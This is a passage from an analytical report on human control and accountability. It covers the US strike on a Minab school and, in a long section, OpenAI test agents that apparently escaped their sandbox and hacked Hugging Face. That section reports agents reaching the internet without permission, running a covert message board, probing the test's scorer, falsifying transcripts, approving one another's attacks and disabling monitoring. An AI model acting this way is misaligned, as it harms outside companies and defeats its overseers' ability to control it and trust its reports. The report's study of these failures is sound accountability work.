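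## The Minab school strike: what human approval of a target proves

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children. There is no final count, though Iranian state media put the total at 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. British regulators could trace TSB's failure to Carlos Abarca partly because they already had a record of his duties. The US military also has people approve its targets, but it has not said who approved this one or what they knew.

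A Tomahawk flies to a location that people give it, so no autonomous weapon chose the school. American targeting normally involves analysts, lawyers and commanders. They used Maven Smart System, Palantir's program for planning military operations, which combines more than 150 sources of data. Palantir was the developer, and US Central Command, which ran the attack, was the deployer. The operators were the staff who reviewed and approved targets. Nobody disputes that people made the final decision, but it is unclear whether they had a real chance to decide differently.

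### What investigators reportedly found

The Pentagon began a full investigation in March 2026 but has not released its report. The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which relies on unnamed officials who worked on the investigation. They described a series of missed chances to prevent the strike and no single decisive mistake.

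The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and that by 2018 it had brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. American records still classified it as a Guard facility. Bloomberg reported that an analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 but had recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database used for targeting.

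Three CNN sources cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) said that the military's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored these alerts for "expediency". One source added that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the school, but that this finding never reached the database either.

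The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times also blamed the pace of the campaign, which hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff spent hours preparing a list of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. That time does not include the later reviews by lawyers and commanders.

Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut staff across several of these teams by about 90%, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. The officials said the military had also decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine. It is unclear whether a review would have exposed the error.

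Finally, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why they expected this.

### Old data or too much trust in software

In the first weeks after the strike, many critics blamed AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign instead blamed human analysts, who in their view had missed publicly available information about the school and changes in satellite images. The compound was a "deliberate" target, meaning the military had selected it in advance, probably from a list built up over decades. At that time, the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

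Maven can suggest targets and help rank them, and it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. But in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo, a legal researcher, concluded from early reporting that Claude was unlikely to have been the main cause of the strike.

The database's history supports the view that human error was to blame. The school had been misclassified for about a decade, so analysts had failed to correct the record long before anyone was in a hurry. A slower process using the same records might have produced the same target.

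That explains only how the error arose. The later accounts of over-reliance on Maven help explain why nobody caught it. If staff believed the software was checking the age of the data, they had less reason to check it themselves. The two explanations are compatible, and the officials who described the investigation gave both.

Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

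Palantir's answer is reasonable about the database, since Palantir did not classify the school, but weaker about what users believed. Palantir employs several former senior military officers, some of whom have security clearances and work at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. If they knew that staff were relying on Maven for a check it did not perform, Palantir could have corrected the staff. Training materials and support messages might show whether it did.

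The accounts also conflict on whether the software gave a warning. CNN's sources described alerts that officials ignored, and Asser Institute researcher Bo writes that such platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks. The officials who described the investigation said staff had wrongly expected Maven to flag old data. The alerts may have appeared in another program, or on screens that the staff who relied on Maven did not see.

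After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target for inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the function had already found some anomalies. An automated check was therefore technically possible, and the school was probably not the only doubtful entry.

### Five questions about the approval

The table applies the five questions about control to the people who approved the school as a target. Its middle column relies on the accounts in the Los Angeles Times, The New Arab and Albergotti.

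| Question | What is reported | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | Reviewers would have removed a target they recognised as a school | Cases in which someone rejected a target, and what happened next |
| **Information** | The record still classified the site as military; the 2019 note was in another system | Copies of what each reviewer's screen displayed |
| **Time** | Preparing lists took minutes; people normally recheck targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Time stamps for each target and the number of reviewers |
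| **Means** | Satellite images, internet searches and image-comparison software existed; the civilian-harm team had one member | Staffing records and logs of who had access to each tool |
| **Use** | Officials reportedly ignored alerts; it is unclear whether anyone requested an image comparison | A log of who dismissed each alert, when and on whose orders |

What the person who approved the target knew matters most. The US military as a whole had the facts, but the approver may not have. If the alerts reached the approver, approving the target without a further check was a serious personal failure. If somebody earlier in the process dismissed the alerts and passed on a file that showed no sign of a problem, the approver could do little more than trust it. Responsibility would then lie with the person who dismissed the alerts and with anyone who told staff to put speed first.

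The military also created its own shortage of time. A building that has been on a list for years does not require a decision in minutes, as an incoming missile does. The United States chose when to attack and how many targets to hit on the first day. One team reviewing 1,000 targets over 48 hours without a break would have had under three minutes per target. Ten teams dividing the work would have had almost half an hour per target, enough to compare two satellite images. The Pentagon has not disclosed how many reviewers it had.

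A long target list is also likely to contain errors, even when errors are rare. If only one entry in 500 were wrong, a list of 1,000 targets would contain two mistakes on average. A commander who knows this cannot treat a generally reliable database as proof that any particular building is a military target.

As with Uber's two reviewers, the approval proves only that the school went through a human process. It doesn't show what anyone examined. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, tracking failed because the process responded to an old classification instead of the presence of children. Tracing is in doubt because some of the staff who relied on Palantir's software apparently didn't know what it failed to check, although Palantir did.

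### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American military had a similar problem with the Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In both cases, the system had classified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile.

In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The aircraft's flight path matched the system's broad criteria for a missile that homes in on radar, and the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had no direct link to headquarters because their communications equipment had not arrived, and their training taught them to react quickly and trust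 the system. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited.

The Patriot crew had a reason to hurry because they believed a missile was coming towards them, while the planners of the Minab strike faced no such threat. But in both cases, people approved a classification with little help in questioning it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot operators needed more involvement and control. It also pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected.

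Both inquiries published at least a summary within two years, even though the weapon they examined was still in service. Military secrecy therefore does not rule out a public account of how people and software failed together.

### Precautions and war crimes

The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the United States clearly failed to take all feasible precautions at Minab, and that the strike was therefore not a blameless mistake.

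What is feasible depends on the circumstances. Here the military chose the date, commercial satellite images showed the playground, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The Pentagon would therefore have a poor defence if it argued that nobody can recheck 1,000 sites in detail before a surprise attack.

Failing to take precautions breaches the law but is not in itself a war crime, which also requires a guilty state of mind. The Asser Institute's Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She thinks it would be hard to deny that the people who selected the school at least accepted the risk of hitting civilians. That may be true of someone who dismissed an alert, but it goes too far for a reviewer who saw only a file describing a military site.

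In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission reached a similar conclusion about the United States as a whole. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was indiscriminate and a war crime. The mission concluded that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, and that their failure to update their data "went beyond mere negligence". It interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, photographs and videos for its report, which also covered Iran's killing of protesters.

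KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* explains why the mission attributed the strike to the United States. No other party to the war has Tomahawks, and media reports indicated that a preliminary American inquiry had found US forces responsible. Survivors said the school was hit twice, which helped persuade the mission that the school was the intended target and had not been hit by a stray missile.

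The evidence that American forces hit the school is strong, but the finding of recklessness is less secure because the mission could not examine what the people involved had seen or been told. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. A prosecutor might also be unable to prove that any one person was reckless if knowledge was spread across the organisation, for example if one analyst knew about the walls, another dismissed an alert and a commander approved the file.

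The White House replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the report no credibility, Gulf News reported, and the Pentagon declined to comment. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission called for independent investigations and full compensation for victims. The mission cannot prosecute, but courts could use its findings. The International Criminal Court is an unlikely venue because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it and its statute generally requires intent and knowledge, a higher standard than recklessness.

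### Command responsibility and Directive 3000.09

The direct liability of commanders who order an attack depends on what they knew and intended. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they can also be guilty of crimes their subordinates commit. A prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

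The doctrine seems well suited to a long chain of decisions, but it requires an underlying crime. If every subordinate was merely careless, there may be no war crime for the commander to answer for. Under American military law, negligence can be charged as a lesser offence, dereliction of duty. That offence would fit an officer who skipped a check, if investigators could establish that the check was required and that the officer knew or should have known it was.

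The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, would add little. Its January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires those who authorise or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the laws of war. It sets special review procedures for weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input, but it treats a weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected as semi-autonomous.

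A Tomahawk aimed at a fixed building would satisfy that requirement. The directive governs weapon systems, so it does not set a minimum time for humans to review a list that software helped prepare, or require reviewers to see how old the data is. A policy can therefore guarantee human judgment over the launch without requiring anyone to check the facts behind that judgment.

Civil courts, which forced Tesla to hand over its data, are unlikely to help the families. American law bars claims against the government for damages arising from wartime combat. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court extended this protection to the makers of a warship's targeting system after the ship shot down an Iranian airliner. The decision suggests that a suit against Palantir would probably fail before the families could obtain the company's records.

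### What the Pentagon has withheld

The Los Angeles Times reported that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, promised Congress transparency. Yet in July President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* calls the investigation independent and reports that investigators interviewed service members involved. But Cooper, whose command carried out the strike, ordered the investigation. Unlike an air-crash investigator, he does not work for a separate agency.

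Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In November the Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth. One article accused him of ignoring laws that require US forces to minimise civilian casualties, and cited Minab (The Korea Times, *What are the impeachment articles facing Pete Hegseth?*, 2026). Hegseth denied wrongdoing. On 10 November the House of Representatives voted 211 to 204 to send the articles to committee, which effectively ended the impeachment attempt (NPR, *House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth*, 2026).

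The report remained unpublished after the elections that month. According to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian article that draws on reporting by The Atlantic, the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike by 22 November and had refused requests from members of both parties to visit military bases. Democrats, who take control of the House in January 2027, have promised vigorous investigations of Hegseth's Pentagon. A House majority can issue subpoenas, although the administration could resist them in court.

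Secrecy limits every route to accountability. A military prosecutor can see classified files but works within the organisation under suspicion. The UN mission is independent but had no access to them. Congress can demand the files but has not received the report, and the families may never get far enough in court to request the files. Some secrecy is legitimate, since target files can expose intelligence sources. But the Pentagon could hide those sources and still publish when the alerts appeared, what rank of officer dismissed them and how long the reviews took.

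### Two more years of talks in Geneva

In November 2026, countries at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The convention restricts particular types of weapon, and Article 36 first promoted "meaningful human control" in its talks. Anews reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, so countries have not decided whether it will be binding.

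UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that countries had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, as 163 states had urged in a UN General Assembly committee. The Red Cross committee wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and limits on other autonomous weapons.

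Even a strict treaty of this kind might not cover a strike like Minab, where software helped people choose the target and a conventional missile hit it. To cover such strikes, the drafters would have to regulate how targets are prepared as well as the weapon, for example by requiring a recent check of each site and a record of who checked it.

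## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face: one company in every role

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had built the models, set up the tests and employed the people who supervised them, so it was both developer and deployer, and its staff were the operators. After the Minab strike, Palantir could answer that the military was responsible for the data, but OpenAI had no partner it could hold responsible. The dispute is therefore about how well OpenAI controlled its own agents.

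### From a hacking test to a real attack

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands. It reads its task, writes its reasoning, issues a command, reads the result and repeats until it finishes or reaches a set limit. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the agents' commands can reach. OpenAI intended the agents in these tests to have no access to the open internet or to one another.

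The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. To pass, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with hacking. Most of the agents that joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

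The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; at about this time an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they do not stop |
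| 4–5 July | Agents' activity causes an internal service to fail; staff find that someone has taken administrator control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, take credentials and some internal data, and copy private code |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
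| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | Agents take control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters; an alert prompts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and did not mention the message board or the earlier escapes. It disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and published its 37-page technical report on 26 August.

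The logs of the attack are fairly reliable because two companies kept them separately. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Volvo's modules provided the same kind of independent check in Tempe. But the public has only OpenAI's account of what happened inside the company in May and June.

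### Warnings before the attack

The 27 June alert is the most important evidence about human control. Staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call team then advised that there was no need to stop the run, and OpenAI gives no reason for that advice.

A week later the service failed, and the next day a security team found that it had been compromised at administrator level. They took it offline, closed the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of this response did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered, although other staff had found it in June and an internal team had seen similar activity in May. This information apparently did not reach the people deciding whether to restart the tests, just as the analyst's note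 about the school in Minab never reached the database that planners used.

OpenAI's staff had the authority to stop a run, and they had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in. They also had the means, since they took the whole service offline on 5 July, although OpenAI has since begun building tools to halt tests faster. But they lacked a shared understanding of what the agents were doing and a clear rule about when to stop them.

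The on-call staff had the best chance to stop the run in June, and their advice was wrong. But OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. If the old rules were vague, the managers responsible for them share the blame, and blaming only the on-call staff would make them the moral crumple zone of this case.

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should" have. OpenAI concedes more in the blog post, because "should" implies that staff already knew enough to act.

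### What the agents wrote

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

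Wijk and colleagues found from the agents' written reasoning that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, as one would infer from the server logs alone. But within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

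One agent also wrote in its reasoning that using a leaked credential against an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", then returned to its goal. A prosecutor could use such a note to prove a human hacker's guilty state of mind, but a court cannot try an agent. The note does show that OpenAI's own systems held plainly worded evidence of the attack while it was still going on. It does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack, because nobody was reading the note at the time.

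An agent's written reasoning may not describe what caused its action, so investigators need to compare it with what the agent did next. In some of OpenAI's examples, the two match. Several agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. But OpenAI chose these few examples, so they do not show how often the agents' stated reasons matched their conduct.

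Messages between agents are better evidence of how the group worked, because other agents acted on them. One agent handed out about 10% of the assignments on the board during the periods when it was active. In one exchange, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. An investigator who finds an approval in an agent's log therefore has to establish whether a person gave it. Approval from another agent is even weaker than nominal review, because no human takes part.

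Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained small parts that agents had falsified. A transcript therefore reliably proves what an agent did only where it agrees with records the agent could not alter, such as the victim's own logs. A tamper-evident log would not help if the entry was false when it was written.

### The monitoring that was not running

OpenAI already had AI monitors that could read its agents' reasoning as they worked. It used them to look for signs of misconduct in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

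That is believable, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But the claim is about a system that OpenAI improved using what it learned from the attack. OpenAI does not say how many false alarms that system would have raised, and staff who receive too many alerts tend to ignore them. The monitors also might not stay on, since OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, according to California's lawsuit (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

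An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the run on 27 June. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that, after the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At Hugging Face, the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one server to controlling several server clusters, so people had time to intervene, unlike George McGee, who had 1.65 seconds in his Tesla.

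OpenAI's reason for removing safeguards explains why it had no filter to block hacking, but not why it had no monitor. A filter would have made it impossible to measure how well the models could hack. A monitor that only read the agents' reasoning and alerted staff would not have affected the results, and the need for it was greater without a filter. Uber made a similar mistake when it switched off the Volvo's automatic braking and also cut the second operator.

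OpenAI wrote in its blog post that companies must keep their AI systems under "meaningful human control". These tests fell short when judged by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking failed because the agents pursued a passing score by means that defeated the testers' reason for running the test. Tracing is easier to satisfy here than in most of these cases, since one company trained the models, removed the filters and decided where to use its monitors. OpenAI has not named the people who made those decisions.

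### Six days on site

The outside investigation was unusual for the AI industry. OpenAI gave the researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice when they needed more data. The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. However, the investigation's terms excluded much of what matters for human control.

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI set the period they would study, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. This period excluded the escapes in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster on 19 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its internal investigation, so the researchers did not assess the 27 June decision to let the test continue, though it fell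 within the agreed dates.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their private report to the company included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited them to 30 in the published version, so they had to paraphrase others. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, which influenced some of their decisions about wording and redaction. They stand by their findings, but investigators who need a company's goodwill to investigate future incidents have a reason to be gentle in their reports.

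The amount of material was also a limit. Spending one minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files would take one person almost 1,200 hours, or about 29 working weeks, not counting the transcripts. The researchers delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

One of their footnotes, which readers quoted in the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, shows how this could go wrong. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI that analysed the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board, who were also attackers, had approved the change.

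The researchers found no sign that either reviewer had deliberately misled them. But commenters pointed out that the team had mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. A model from another company might not share the same blind spots, and people could check a random sample of its conclusions. The researchers also could not run the research model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They could read what it did but could not test whether it would have acted differently with solvable tasks or clearer instructions, and tracking requires that kind of evidence.

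### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation oversees, in San Francisco Superior Court. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It makes another for public nuisance, meaning harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

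The table separates the main allegations from what OpenAI has said about the same events.

| California alleges | OpenAI's account | What a court would need to establish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | Staff saw some signs in May and June, and these should have led to an earlier response | Who knew what, and why nobody stopped the tests |
| It misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight | It monitored many of its systems, but its reasoning monitors did not run on these tests | What OpenAI promised, and whether the promise covered internal tests |
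| It admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Its public reports describe fewer cases | What counts as a loss of control, and how serious each one was |
| By its own account, it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack | Its own alert began the investigation, and Hugging Face then helped confirm the link | When each company contacted the other, and what each said |
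| It obstructed the state's investigation | It has engaged constructively with the Attorney General | Which records the state requested and what it received |

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the figure of 80 exceeds both what OpenAI had made public and what outside researchers had found, which supports California's complaint about secrecy. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are incidents OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and the number means little unless we know how many tests OpenAI ran.

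The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. California calls it "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and agents that led one another astray, and stresses that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI is right that its staff could not have predicted those particular flaws, but it had good reason to expect trouble of this general kind. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of the tasks might be impossible, and before the attack, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by an OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. In May, agents had already used other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission, and by 5 July, staff also knew that an internal service had been taken over. Matthias's responsibility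 gap, in which nobody can be held responsible for what a learning machine does, therefore does not fit this case well. In any case, California law bars developers from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm on its own.

The claim about misleading statements may be easier to prove than the public nuisance claim, because it depends on comparing OpenAI's promises with its records. For the nuisance claim, California has to rely more on the risk of future harm than on harm already done, because the July attack hurt only a few organisations. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone who relies on a connected computer, and that this threat outweighs the testing's social value. OpenAI can reply that the public benefits when a company finds out how well a model can hack before releasing it. That is a good reason to run such tests, but it doesn't justify running them without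 monitors.

California wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and restore money or property it gained through unfair competition. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

That would be trivial for OpenAI, although the total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement separately. The orders would matter more. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), they would force OpenAI to set up monitoring and secure test environments.

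OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and new safeguards. The claim about other laboratories has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems broke into places they should not have. This could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry at the time, as Tesla argued about driver monitoring, but it does not address the charge that OpenAI's own assurances were untrue.

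### Preserving the evidence

Stopping an attack can destroy evidence of it. When OpenAI rebuilt the failed service in early July, it wiped the agents' message board but kept a copy of the old storage. On 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they later reinstalled the software on compromised machines. These steps were sensible, but each could erase traces that a court might want unless someone had copied them first.

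For this reason, lawyers often send a company a preservation demand, a letter listing the records it must not delete. American law generally requires a company to keep relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit, and a formal demand makes it hard for the company to claim later that it did not expect one. If data disappeared anyway, the demand could help prove the intent that federal courts require for an adverse inference.

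State officials began pressing OpenAI for answers well before California sued. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency and accountability, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says OpenAI had "released" the model, although OpenAI was testing it internally. On 24 August Alabama announced a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for evidence (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

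The records worth preserving after an AI incident include transcripts, messages, network logs, the staff's discussions of each alert and the exact version of the model. OpenAI says it has moved the research model into restricted storage. A court-appointed expert could therefore still test it under controlled conditions, which the outside researchers could not do.

### Investigators and auditors

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. *The Decoder*'s "After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations" reports that the investigations would cover what motives drove an agent's misconduct and how training and deployment had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review the investigations. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

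The terms of METR's visit are the best argument for compulsory access. Some LessWrong commenters called for access like that of the NTSB, which does not need an aircraft maker's invitation to investigate a crash. An investigator with legal powers could choose which dates and decisions to examine, interview the on-call staff and publish without the company's approval. Companies have a fair interest in protecting trade secrets and details that would help attackers, but an independent body could decide what to withhold. Investigators would also no longer have to worry that a company might not invite them back after a critical report.

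The US government has so far chosen a voluntary arrangement, which NPR describes as nonbinding. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, under a White House accord signed in September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before those standards exist.

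Unlike an accident investigator, an auditor could find a weakness before an attack. At OpenAI, an auditor could have asked which tests ran without monitors and who had to approve that. But the companies will hire the auditors themselves, and an auditor who sees only written policies could miss a decision like the one on 27 June. To judge whether staff can stop a test, the auditor would need to set off an alarm during a live run and time how long staff take to shut the run down.

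## Laws that settle in advance who keeps records and who answers

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI chose which dates outside researchers could study. In the Key Largo case, the plaintiffs needed a hacker to recover Tesla's crash data. Four recent laws are meant to settle who must keep and share records, and who is responsible for harm, before anyone is hurt. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs of certain AI systems and to have competent people oversee them. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court can order a developer to hand over evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the developer doesn't. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes a named company responsible for how each self-driving vehicle drives. California's AB 316 stops companies from arguing in court that an AI caused the harm by itself.

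As of early December 2026, only AB 316 applies in full. The directive covers products released from 9 December, the AI Act's main duties start a year later at the earliest, and the core of the British law is not yet in force.

An imaginary accident helps to compare these laws. A driverless delivery van hits a pedestrian at a crossing and breaks her leg. One company developed the van and its software. A parcel company deploys it, and one of the parcel company's employees supervises the van from a control room. The log for the minute of the collision is missing.

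### The AI Act's logs and overseers

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which it sets out in two annexes (*Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024, AGORA's archive copy of the law as adopted). Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, dismissing workers or assessing claims for public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The Act calls the developer the "provider".

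Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must make the system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, and must help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. The article mostly leaves the details to developers and technical standards, and is specific only about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a street. Logs for these systems must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

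For other systems, the Act does not expressly require a log of who reviewed an output or whether they changed it. A company could therefore comply with Article 12 and still be unable to prove what its reviewers did. Uber could not prove what its reviewers had done when it removed drivers from its app.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice when something is wrong, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

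These articles cover the authority, information and means a person needs to control a system, but neither sets a minimum time for review. If a deployer gave its reviewers a few seconds per case, a regulator would have to argue that the reviewers lacked the "necessary support" or that their oversight was not effective.

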